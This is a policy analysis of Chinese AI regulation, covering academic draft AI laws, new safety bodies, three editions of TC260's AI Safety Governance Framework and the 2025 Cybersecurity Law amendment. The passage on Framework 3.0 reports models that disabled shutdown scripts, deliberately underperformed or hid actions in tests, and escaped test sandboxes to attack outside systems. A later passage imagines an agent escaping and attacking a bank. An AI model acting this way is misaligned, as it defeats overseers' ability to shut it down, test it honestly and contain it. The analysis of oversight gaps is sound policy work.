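Chinese officials never published a draft AI law, so the best evidence of what one might have contained comes from academics. Chinese legal scholars often write a complete bill while the government is still deciding what it wants. DigiChina's *Forum* on the first academic draft of an AI law explains that such texts sometimes contribute directly to an official bill and sometimes have no effect. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, drafted a privacy law in 2005 at a government office's request. The project then stalled for years, and little of the team's text survives in the law that took effect in 2021.

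A different CASS group, led by Zhou Hui, released version 1.0 of its Model Law on 16 August 2023, the day after the Interim Measures took effect. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) gives all 73 articles in English. Version 2.0 followed on 16 April 2024. Its drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024).

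A rival group of seven, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, had published its own bill a month before version 2.0. One of the seven worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. CSET translated Zhang, Yang and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2024), but its cover note misleadingly calls the bill a preliminary draft of "China's proposed AI Law". The Chinese title labels it a "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars".

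Neither group was writing for the government, though both included people close to it. The same is true of later proposals, such as the Zhejiang University draft of October 2026.

| Subject | CASS Model Law 1.0, August 2023 | Zhang and colleagues, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new National AI Office | Existing departments, each in its own field, with a coordination mechanism above them |
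| Licensing | Permit before developing or offering anything on a "negative list"; filing for everything else | Permit only where another law or regulation requires one; registration for "critical AI" |
| Large models | Risk management, an outside supervisory body and a yearly public report | Above a certain size, the duties for critical AI, including a yearly risk assessment and an emergency plan |
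| General AI | No separate article | "Value alignment", regular safety assessments and reports to regulators |
| Compensation for harm | Due from a developer or provider that breached its duties, unless it proves it was not at fault | Due from a provider that breached its duties; for critical AI, due unless the provider proves it was not at fault |
| Highest fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |
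| Outside the law | No general exemption for research or open-source models | Personal use, scientific research, and free and open-source AI; separate military rules |

### One regulator or many

The CASS group wanted to end what Chinese officials call "nine dragons governing the water", where several agencies claim authority over the same thing. The National AI Office it proposed would write rules, monitor risks, run an emergency system and investigate violations. Xi gave the Politburo similar tasks in April 2025, but the CASS group would have made one organisation responsible for them.

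Mingli Shi, a contributor to DigiChina's forum, doubted that creating a National AI Office would be enough. Legal scholars had also asked for a single privacy regulator, but the 2021 privacy law instead made the CAC the coordinator, and enforcement remained split between the CAC, the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police and others. Shi thought the AI office would need explicit powers to investigate and enforce, and that the law would also have to limit what the existing agencies could do. Those agencies had obvious reasons to resist, especially the CAC, whose position in AI rests on its control of filing.

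Zhang and colleagues avoided this dispute by leaving supervision with "the relevant departments" and placing a coordination mechanism above them, without saying who would run it. A bill like this would have been easier to get through the ministries, but it would have done little to settle who is responsible for a dangerous model.

### The negative list

A negative list is a list of restricted activities, and anything not on it is open to all. Under the CASS draft, a company would need a permit before starting research and development on a listed product. The applicant would have to be a legal entity established in mainland China, with a Chinese citizen in charge, qualified safety staff and an emergency plan. Officials would have 45 days to decide, extendable by ten, and would have to explain any refusal in writing, guarantees that applicants for the CAC's large-model filing did not have.

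The group's draft leaves the list to the regulator, which is to consider a system's importance and the harm that could follow if someone attacked, altered, destroyed or misused it. Both Shi and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, noted in the forum that the law's effect would depend on what officials put on the list. The criteria are better suited to criminal misuse of a model than to a model escaping its developers' control, although the draft separately requires developers and providers to keep AI under human supervision.

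The Model Law might have loosened the existing system for anything not on the list. A provider would only have had to file after launch, by the same deadlines as in the old algorithm registry. An unlisted chatbot could therefore have launched without the official testing that large-model filing involves, unless the CAC had kept that procedure under its own rules.

The drafters kept the list in version 2.0. Akin Gump reported that they separated licensing more clearly from registration to avoid overburdening companies with compliance work.

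### Powerful models

The most unusual article in the CASS draft covers foundation models, the large general models that other companies build on. It would require their developers to set up an independent body of mainly outside members to supervise development, and to stop serving customers who seriously broke the law. Qiheng Chen, in the forum, saw the article as an improvement on the Interim Measures, which treat the maker of a model and the company that puts it in an app as the same kind of provider. But the draft does not define a foundation model or give the independent body any power to halt a project.

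Zhang and colleagues classify foundation models as critical AI if the models reach "a certain level" of computing power, parameters and use, but leave the exact thresholds to be set later. They also include AI in critical infrastructure and AI that significantly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity. Developers would have to name a person responsible for safety, and regulators could carry out random inspections and tests.

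A separate article covers general AI, which the draft defines as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in many fields. Developers of general AI would have to assess its safety regularly, report the results and use "value alignment", meaning techniques for making a model act in line with human values. This provision comes closer to addressing frontier risk than any other in the two drafts, but it includes no test for dangerous capabilities and no threshold at which development must stop.

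The exemptions could undo much of this. A laboratory that keeps a very capable model for its own engineers is not covered by the Interim Measures. The CASS draft would require it to get permission before starting if such models were on the negative list. Under Zhang and colleagues' draft, it could argue that its work was scientific research and therefore exempt. If it then released the model free as open source, the law would not apply to the model. This would be a large gap in China, where companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish models for anyone to download.

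It was still reasonable to ease the compliance burden on open-source developers somewhat. Chen had criticised version 1.0 for treating them like everyone else, since researchers may lack the money for continuous compliance work. According to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024), version 2.0 added detail on open source.

### Fines and liability

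Both drafts would have allowed much heavier penalties. Under the scholars' draft, fines could reach 50 million yuan, 500 times the usual limit for a departmental rule, or more if based on a percentage of annual revenue. Officials could also have closed a business or revoked its licences without the legal doubt that surrounds suspensions under the Interim Measures.

Zhang and colleagues went further on private lawsuits. A victim could claim punitive damages from someone who knew of a major safety risk and failed to act. The provider of a foundation model would share liability for an illegal product built on it if the provider knew, or should have known, about the illegal use. Open-source models would again be exempt.

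Both groups also proposed a trial scheme with reduced liability for companies, and reduced or waived penalties for those with effective compliance systems. Each gave a chapter to state support for the industry, including shared computing power and data.

Wang and colleagues call the Model Law centralised and precautionary, and the rival draft flexible and tiered. All five of their names also appear in the list of drafters in Zhou, Cao and colleagues' *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, so the description probably comes from inside the CASS group. It is accurate on the regulator and the negative list, but overstates the difference between the two drafts on almost everything else.

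### The case for a statute and the case against haste

Supporters of a law argued it would help business as well as safety. Wang Jun, one of the CASS drafters, said consumer distrust was holding the industry back, and that "clear and specified obligations can significantly improve the business environment". Experts who spoke to Global Times in June 2023 wanted a law that covered research, supply chains and applications, and thought it urgent because the industry was growing fast.

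Wang Hongyu's speech in July 2024 was the most authoritative case for waiting. Wang accepted that AI carried risks but warned against exaggerating them, because too much concern for safety could hold back the technology and make China lose its competitive position. The guiding principle was that "not developing" is the greatest lack of *anquan*. Wang also cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required a person to walk in front of every self-propelled road vehicle, as an example of how early regulation can harm an industry.

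Wang's alternative was to proceed in stages:

- Courts and legislators would first interpret existing law more flexibly, for example on the use of copyrighted work to train models.
- Local governments or the State Council would write rules for particular uses, as they had for connected cars.
- Where a problem needed new law, the legislature would amend a statute or pass a short, narrow one.

A general AI law would cover only questions common to the whole field, and the criminal law might need changes to deal with serious abuse.

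Legislators were already including AI provisions in proposals for several other laws. Wang and colleagues point to rules on self-driving cars in a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law and on AI-written dissertations in the Academic Degrees Law. They also favour legislating in phases, despite their apparent links to the Model Law.

The history of the privacy law supports both sides. The 2005 draft was out of date by the time the government returned to it, which is a reason not to write the details of a fast-moving technology into a statute. But it also took China 16 years to get from that draft to a privacy law in force.

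Legislating in stages is sensible for copyright or self-driving cars, because there are existing laws to interpret or amend. Chen asked in the forum which new harms from AI existing law cannot deal with. Loss of control over a model that a company uses only internally is a strong candidate. According to Geopolitechs, Wang Hongyu's list of challenges included intellectual property, liability, network security and data protection, and ethics, but not loss of control.

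## Bodies and frameworks created after the 2024 call for a supervision system

When the Third Plenum called in July 2024 for a system to supervise AI safety, the CAC had already been assessing public chatbots for almost a year. Officials, research institutes and companies have since added an association, new standards groups, three editions of a governance framework, a guide to handling emergencies and several rounds of voluntary commitments. None of the bodies in the table below can fine a developer or stop a launch.

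| Body | Founded | Parent or sponsor | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | February 2025 | Its member institutes | Represents China abroad |
| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | 2002 | Standardization Administration of China, guided by the CAC | Writes standards, including the one used in filing |
| Industry ministry's AI standards committee | December 2024 | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Writes standards for industry |
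| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | 1957 | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Research, standards and model testing |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2020 | Shanghai city government | Research and model testing |
| Beijing AI Safety Institute | September 2024 | Beijing city authorities | Research and security tools |
| AI Industry Alliance | 2017 | Run from CAICT | Collects companies' safety commitments |

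Four of the seven are older than the directive. No public figures show how many people or how much money any of them devotes to frontier risk.

### An association that faces abroad

From late 2023, Britain, the United States and other countries set up government institutes to test advanced AI models, and the institutes formed a network that did not include China. Days before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the Chinese government appeared to put forward its own equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). Its Chinese name more accurately calls it a "research network". Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe a network of existing institutions that, unlike the British and American institutes,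 has no role in testing models.

CnAISDA's first public event shows how much it depends on its members. *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that the institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute organised the session in Paris on progress in AI and its applications. Five months later, CnAISDA hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference reports that the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned at the plenary that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

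Outside specialists mostly agree about CnAISDA's purpose. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* judged it unlikely to work like the British or American institutes in the short term. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* concludes that China has so far built "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system", one not yet equipped for much research, testing or policy work of its own. CnAISDA gives foreign institutes a useful Chinese counterpart to talk to, but it does not provide the domestic supervision that the plenum called for.

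### Two ministries, two sets of standards

TC260 has more influence over companies, because it wrote the standard that the CAC uses in filing. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #26* reported in 2026 that TC260 had a new AI safety working group, and the committee's plan for the year made agent safety one of six priorities. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. One of them, OpenClaw, spread quickly in China in early 2026 and prompted several warnings from cybersecurity authorities.

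TC260 followed with a report on agents that proposes six areas for standards, including testing, connections between agents, and groups of agents working together. Concordia AI, in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, expects a basic security framework to come first. A standard would improve on the improvised warnings about OpenClaw, though it would probably be recommended rather than mandatory.

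The industry ministry set up its own AI standards committee five months after the plenum, with CAICT as secretariat. In April 2026, the ministry and nine other bodies issued measures on ethics review of AI research. The ministry's committee and TC260, which is under a different ministry, now both write AI safety standards. Their subjects differ somewhat because TC260 starts from cybersecurity and the industry ministry's committee from industrial use, but both cover agents and large models.

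### Three editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260's best-known product is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and recommended responses that it has rewritten every September since 2024. The first edition appeared less than eight weeks after the plenum closed, but TC260 had probably begun drafting it before the plenum met. In the English text, SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), the committee presents the document as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals that Xi addressed to other countries in October 2023, rather than as a response to the plenum's directive.

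Lin (2025) reports in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* that the government drafted the second edition with research organisations and leading companies. The third came out on 14 September 2026 at the opening of national cybersecurity week. The China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre were among the bodies that worked on it under CAC guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

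| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Flaws in the technology; dangers in its use | Adds knock-on effects, such as those on jobs and ethics | Same three classes, with separate headings for agents and robots |
| Loss of control | A future possibility: AI copies itself and tries to seize power | Preventing it becomes a governing principle | Early signs reported in existing models |
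| Misuse | Help for non-experts with weapons and cyberattacks | Weapons knowledge that extremists could extract from a model | Cyberattacks ordered in plain language by unskilled attackers |
| Open models | Flaws spread to products built on a shared model | Growing concern about abuse | Users can strip out safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy |
| Agents | No separate heading | No separate heading | Four kinds of risk and an appendix of their own |

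*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes a shift in emphasis between the first two editions, from a fixed list of risks to managing a system over its whole life. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) presents the second edition as a roadmap for future standards that shows growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

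The third edition treats loss of control much more concretely. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) the drafters list it first among ordinary defects of models, a few lines below false answers. A model may break rules to finish a task, take system permissions nobody gave it, deceive its testers or hide what it can do. A boxed section gives reported cases:

- Some models, told to shut down, changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working.
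- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better result.
- Some escaped an isolated test environment and broke into real outside systems to raise their scores.

The last case closely resembles the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes safety testing less reliable, which is a problem for China because its main control on AI is a test before launch.

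The preface goes further. It describes signs that AI is beginning to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and raises the question of whether people will be able to foresee or control where it goes. It also calls for research on shared international norms for "catastrophic risks". But its only advice on self-improvement is to pay attention and stay vigilant, and it calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (*diyi yaowu*).

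The drafters also quickly adopted the leadership's language. One of the five principles in version 3.0 repeats Xi's sequence of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and his phrase about always keeping AI under human control. The preface refers to the four questions Xi had posed in Shanghai two months earlier.

### Open and closed models in version 3.0

The passages on open models matter commercially as well as for safety, because China's leading developers give away many of their best models. TC260 concedes the main problem, that users who download a model can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall or update the copies. It also criticizes closed models because their makers alone design the safeguards, using rules that outsiders can't easily audit, and because the models may misjudge a situation.

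The Hugging Face incident probably influenced this passage. A review in the CAC's magazine, published the day after the framework, says Hugging Face asked closed American models for help during the attack, but they refused because their safety rules were too rigid. According to the review, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu then resolved the crisis. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Chinese developers make the same case for open models in general, partly because security teams can inspect and adapt them for defence. The argument has some force for cyber defence, where both sides need capable tools, but it is much weaker for biological weapons, where one misuse could do harm that no defender could undo with the same model.

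On Chinese state television, an interviewer said that version 3.0 of the framework prohibits certain ways of downloading and using open models, and called these "red lines". The guest, Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law, described the framework as a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, though it is not compulsory (transcript in 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) makes the same point in English and adds that companies can win users' trust by following the framework.

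The framework is not binding, but it could gain force if the CAC made its contents part of the filing process, as it did with the committee's chatbot standard. That precedent is discouraging for frontier risk, because the standard lost its only sentence on the subject in 2025, while the committee was writing more about loss of control in the framework. This may simply be because the two documents have different purposes.

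### Planning for an AI emergency

Of the measures the leaders called for, emergency planning has advanced furthest on paper. The Party and the State Council revised the national emergency response plan in February 2025 and added AI safety to it. On 22 September that year, TC260 published a practice guide for classifying AI incidents, grading their severity and responding to them. The guide doesn't explicitly address frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

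The legally binding duties come from cybersecurity rules. China has a national plan for cybersecurity incidents and a rule on how operators must report them, and the CAC's magazine presents the two as parts of one national system for coordination and notification. If an AI agent broke into a company's servers, that would presumably count as such an incident. It might not count if an agent tried to deceive its testers, or copied itself within its developer's own machines without damaging anything, although a warning would be most useful in those cases.

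At a Politburo study session shortly before he visited a Beijing technology park in February 2026, Xi again asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, this time specifying that they should deal in advance with risks that include technology getting out of control. The published guide and rules mostly cover emergency response. Early warning requires someone to monitor what the most capable models can do before anything goes wrong, and no published document assigns that job to any agency.

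### Laboratories that test without authority

China has organisations that could test models before release. CAICT runs an AI Safety Benchmark, and *AI Safety in China #26* reported that its second version adds frontier risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory has carried out its own evaluations of frontier models, as AI Frontiers describes. The Beijing AI Safety Institute wrote a tool to check OpenClaw's security. All three organisations depend on the state. They can publish their findings, but they cannot require a company to hand over a model before release, and a company can complete filing for a chatbot without putting it through any of their tests.

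Their work is also uneven. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, one CAICT report divides frontier risks into models' resistance to alignment and AI developing self-awareness, and gives agents conversing in a non-human language as an example of self-awareness. The example is poor, because programmers can easily design agents to exchange data in a form people can't read, and such exchanges aren't evidence of awareness. CAICT's results on coding models, published in full for the first time in the same report, are likely to be more useful to a regulator. In the preface to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), CAICT admits that testing AI is getting harder, that defences are still experimental and that older methods of management don't suit AI well.

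Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, made a similar admission when version 3.0 came out. He told state television that China urgently needed regular, professional tests for poisoned training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of a model's safeguards (CNR, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). He did not mention testing how dangerous a model would be if its safeguards failed.

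Some of the most direct public monitoring comes from outside the government. Concordia AI launched the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in July 2026. The next month, its newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported as the headline finding that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, but no Chinese rule requires a regulator to act on such a result.

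### What companies have promised

In December 2024 China's AI Industry Alliance published its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, which 17 companies signed, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. Signatories commit to telling the public about a model's limits and risks. Under the sixth commitment, which is the closest to frontier risk, they are to study risks in advanced uses such as agents and robots, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements", and to share what they learn. The commitment sets no level of danger at which a company should stop.

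China Daily noted with approval that the International AI Safety Report 2026, written by experts from many countries, mentioned these commitments. But signing requires little of a company, and the alliance has no penalty for one that does nothing afterward. According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek did not join a second round of commitments. Its absence shows that a leading developer can decline to take part and continue operating, though it doesn't necessarily mean that DeepSeek's safety work had got worse.

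A few Chinese companies have accepted a stricter international text, which is also voluntary. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined before the Paris summit, as Geopolitechs reported. Signatories agree to define thresholds of intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below those thresholds.

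The China Cyberspace Security Association, an industry body linked to the CAC, formed a committee on AI safety governance with 58 founding members, at the initiative of Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and others (Gao, *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee*). The national internet emergency centre is a member, as are the companies it would have to deal with in a crisis. Their shared membership should speed up the exchange of information, but also make it harder to treat the committee as an independent check.

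These bodies and frameworks may not change laboratories' behaviour much. After visits to the 2026 World AI Conference, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that regulators still focused more on content than on catastrophic risk, and that laboratories largely treated safety as a matter of compliance. Laboratories that treat safety this way will run the tests required for filing and few others.

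### What China has not created

As of early December 2026, China has no single AI regulator, no AI safety institute with a basis in statute, and no legal duty on developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Version 3.0 of the framework announces no change on these points and divides the work among government, companies, industry associations and the public. The China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the drafting bodies, told state television that the intended checks were self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties and spot checks by regulators. This structure would be sensible if the law made the first two compulsory for severe risks.

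The UK AI Security Institute, part of a government department, employs its own technical staff and tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks. Leading companies have voluntarily given it access to models before release, but it cannot demand access to a model or block its release. The CAC can do both for public chatbots through filing, but no published rule requires it to look for dangerous capabilities. China could therefore close much of the gap by adding such tests to filing, without founding a new institute, although this would not cover models that companies keep for their own use.

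The new bodies do badly on the four tests of follow-through. Their texts do not bind companies, and no published document names an organisation responsible for frontier risk. The resources exist, but in the wrong places. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know how to evaluate advanced models often can't give orders, and the officials who can give orders lack specialists. It finds the same gap in the United States, where several agencies share the work and none is clearly responsible for it. China's new bodies also have no enforcement powers.

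### Perhaps the leaders wanted a dispersed system

A good reply to this criticism is that the plenum's decision calls for a *zhidu*, a set of established rules and arrangements, which does not imply a new agency. The official translation, "oversight systems", is plural. Officials could reasonably respond to the plenum's call by strengthening filing, writing standards and dividing the work among ministries. AI causes very different problems in a hospital, a car and a newsfeed, and the agencies that already supervise those fields know more about them than a new AI office would. TC260 can also rewrite its framework every September, so the framework keeps up with the technology better than a statute would. Wen Yuheng calls this pace "small steps, run quickly", and the treatment of agents in version 3.0 is good evidence that it works for identifying risks.

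A dispersed system still needs someone responsible for each risk, and the Central Committee asked for a competent department for every reform in the 2024 decision. Wang Zhiwei named coordination across fields as one of the two weaknesses that most needed attention. Frontier risk is the hardest case because it does not fall within an industry that any ministry oversees.

Suppose a Chinese company trains an agent for its own engineers, and during a test the agent escapes its isolated environment and attacks a bank. Once the bank reports the attack, the police and the CAC can investigate under cybersecurity law, using TC260's guide to grade the incident, and CnAISDA can speak to foreign counterparts. But none of these agencies had a duty to look for the danger before the attack. The company did not have to file the model, because the public had no access to it. CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory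 might have detected the danger, but only if the company had invited them in.

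## The law slips back and the Cybersecurity Law is amended, 2025

On 14 May 2025 the State Council and the NPC Standing Committee released their legislative plans for the year, and neither included a draft AI law. Less than three weeks earlier, Xi had told the Politburo study session that officials should speed up work on AI laws and regulations. By the end of the year the legislature had added one article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The CAC had also brought in detailed rules on labelling AI-generated content, and the State Council had set targets for how widely China should use AI.

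### What changed in the plans

In 2023 and 2024 the State Council named a draft Artificial Intelligence Law among the bills it was preparing to submit. Its 2025 plan lists 25 such bills, and the AI law is not among them. Instead, in one short sentence at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture, the State Council promises to "advance legislative work on the healthy development of artificial intelligence". The plan's annex does not mention AI, and neither does Xinhua's English summary of the plan, *China's State Council outlines legislative priorities for 2025* (2025).

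The NPC Standing Committee hardly changed its wording on AI between 2024 and 2025. Its *全国人大常委会2024年度立法工作计划* (2024) listed AI as a subject area at the end of the preparatory tier, and its 2025 plan kept AI in the same place.

| Plan | Wording on AI in 2024 | Wording on AI in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Council | Preparing to submit a draft Artificial Intelligence Law | "Advance legislative work on the healthy development of artificial intelligence" | The bill loses its name and its place on the preparatory list |
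| NPC Standing Committee | Preparatory projects on "network governance and the healthy development of artificial intelligence" | Preparatory projects on "governing illegal online conduct and the healthy development of artificial intelligence" | None for AI |

AI legislation stood still in the legislature's plan while many other bills advanced. The Standing Committee named 22 bills on its preparatory tier in 2024. A year later, 12 of them had moved up to a first reading or beyond, including laws on national parks, social assistance and national development planning. A comprehensive law on finance, which the 2024 plan listed only as a subject for research, had become a named Finance Law due for a first reading in 2025, though it was still waiting for that reading in 2026. A subject area can therefore become a scheduled bill within a year if someone drafts a text.

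In its March 2025 work report, the Standing Committee promised to "intensify research on legislation" for AI, the digital economy and big data, and to revise the Cybersecurity Law that year, according to Xinhua's *China's top legislature vows high-quality legislation, oversight to serve national interest* (2025). The promise of more research suggests that nobody had yet produced a draft AI law.

### Dropped, demoted or stuck

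The consultancy Trivium China wrote in *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) that the AI law "did not advance on the priority ladder". This is accurate for the legislature but understates the law's fall at the State Council. Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) noted the new wording, but its timeline, labeled AI-generated, repeats the old mistake of treating the AI law as a bill due for submission in 2023 and 2024. This makes the law's fall look steeper than it was.

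The State Council effectively demoted the AI law but did not drop it. The plan still commits the government to some kind of legislation on AI, and it ranks the subject above the unlisted projects that ministries are merely to keep studying. But the new sentence leaves open whether the result will be a statute, a State Council regulation or amendments to other laws. The State Council used similar wording for one other subject in the plan, investment abroad, which it also left out of the annex.

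The State Council may just have been bringing its wording into line with the legislature's, which had used the phrase "healthy development of artificial intelligence" since its five-year plan of 2023. Even so, it gave up the more definite of the two versions, with the approval of the Party's central leadership, according to the cover notice dated 4 May, nine days after Xi's speech. Officials had presumably written most of the plan by then, but they could have restored one bill if the leadership had wanted it.

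The State Council's 2025 plan also sets drafting requirements that would make a comprehensive AI law laborious to prepare. A ministry whose draft changes the division of duties between agencies, creates a licence, or involves public spending or tax breaks must get the consent of the offices that control staffing, administrative approvals, finance and tax. The Model Law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences group, with its National AI Office and its permits, would have needed consent from several of these offices. Under the plan, the Ministry of Justice is supposed to refer serious disagreements to a higher level so that they don't drag on, but it can hardly do this for a bill that has no drafter.

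### A delegates' proposal mistaken for a government bill

A month after the plans came out, several English-language trackers reported that China's legislature had proposed an AI law. Their source was a front-page report in *Legal Daily* on 17 June 2025, which the NPC's website carried the same day. Geopolitechs' *China’s AI Law* translates the headline as "Multiple NPC Representatives Propose Drafting an Artificial Intelligence Law". The report was about a proposal that Quan Heng and other delegates had submitted in March, during the NPC's annual session.

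Such proposals are common. Changhao (2025), in *May 2025*, an issue of NPC Observer's newsletter, explains that any delegation, or any group of 30 or more delegates, can submit a "bill" (*yi'an*) asking the legislature to act. A *yi'an* is much further from enactment than the English word "bill" suggests. Delegates submitted 269 in 2025, of which 268 asked for legislation. They can submit one without persuading a ministry to draft the law or the Standing Committee to schedule it, and special committees usually dispose of the requests in year-end reports.

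Digital Policy Alert's *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025) attributed the proposal to the Standing Committee and marked it "under deliberation". Werner (2025), in *China’s National People’s Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*, correctly attributed the proposal to delegates in the text, but the headline credited the whole congress. The article also correctly noted that AI was on the preparatory tier of the 2025 plan, where it had already been the year before.

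The proposal shows what supporters of a statute thought existing law could not do. The law firm Merits & Tree summarises it in its bulletin *人工智能月刊* (2025). Quan and the other delegates argued that the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law each regulate only one ingredient of AI. They also argued that local rules, such as Shanghai's regulation on promoting the AI industry, rank too low and cannot handle systems that operate across provinces. They wanted four classes of AI: prohibited practices, strictly regulated high-risk systems, systems with transparency risks, and low-risk systems. These closely resemble the classes in the European Union's AI Act. The summary also mentions public funding, training for specialists, assessments of AI's effects on society, and rules on compensation, but no duty to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities.

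Delegates' proposals for an AI law made little progress. Changhao (2026), in *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, reviewed the special committees' year-end reports and listed the AI law among the recurring proposals on which they gave no meaningful update. Officials were treating AI in much the same way as the low-altitude economy (drones and other low-flying aircraft), where regulators politely declined delegates' request for a law. The regulators agreed with the idea in principle, but said that the industry was still at a transitional stage and that other countries offered no mature experience to draw on. They preferred to use a mixture of legal instruments, including lower-level regulations, where the need was urgent.

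### The amendment that did pass

The Cybersecurity Law was a convenient place for a provision on AI because its revision was already under way. According to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, the CAC published a first draft in September 2022, mainly to bring the law into line with the data and privacy statutes of 2021. It published a new draft in March 2025. This revision had also slipped, as the Standing Committee had scheduled its first reading for 2024 and then for 2025.

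The draft had no article on AI when the Standing Committee held that first reading in September 2025, Caixin Global reported. The version that went to a second reading on 24 October included one. Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) linked the new article to a growing need for AI governance, and reported that China had 515 million users of generative AI in June, twice as many as six months earlier. The Standing Committee adopted the amendment on 28 October, after two readings instead of the usual three, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

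Wang Xiang, spokesperson for the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, had announced the addition the day before the second reading began. He said the revision was meant to address new challenges that AI poses to the online environment and to promote AI's healthy and orderly development (Cao 2025, *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI*). According to China Policy's *Rationale behind Cybersecurity Law revision*, Wang described the approach as piecemeal and said the changes after the first reading also included a clause on Party leadership and on Xi's instructions for making China a "cyber power".

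The legislature passed the AI article within about seven weeks of a draft that did not contain it, while the rest of the amendment had taken three years. It can evidently move fast on AI when a text is short and no agency loses anything by it.

### What Article 20 says

The new Article 20 has two paragraphs. In the first, the state undertakes to do five things:

- support basic research on AI and the development of key technologies such as algorithms;
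- build up infrastructure, including training data and computing power;
- improve ethical norms for AI;
- strengthen risk monitoring and assessment, and safety supervision;
- promote the use of AI and its healthy development.

The second paragraph commits the state to using AI and other new technologies to improve cybersecurity. It closely follows a sentence in the 2016 law about new network technologies.

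The law firm HSF Kramer (2025) calls the article an "AI governance framework", and Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025) also calls it a framework. That overstates the article, which is a list of intentions. "The state" is the subject of every sentence, and the article does not name an agency or mention companies. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026), a short notice on the amendment, more accurately says that the amendment "affirms state support" for AI development.

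Article 20 describes only what the state does. It places no duties on companies, so a company cannot breach it and officials cannot fine anyone under it. The same law's article on graded protection, which sorts computer networks by how much damage an attack on them would do, also begins with what the state does, but then requires network operators to appoint someone responsible for security, keep logs for at least six months and take measures against attacks. The chapter on legal liability sets fines for operators that don't.

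The article also gives no agency new authority over AI. The state is to monitor risks, but the legislature did not decide whether the CAC, the industry ministry or another agency should do it, what that agency may demand from developers, or what should happen when it finds something dangerous. The legislature also didn't say which risks it meant, so the state could satisfy the text by monitoring either for false news or for models that can write malware.

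The amendment may still help regulators. The CAC has had to base its AI rules on statutes about networks and data. It can now cite a statute that explicitly mentions risk assessment and safety supervision of AI, which should help it defend a future rule on testing. It is uncertain how much the CAC could require on this basis, because a general statement of policy gives only weak support for a demanding obligation. Detailed rules can also take years to follow. Graded protection has been in the Cybersecurity Law since 2016, but in 2025 the implementing regulation was still on the State Council's preparatory list.

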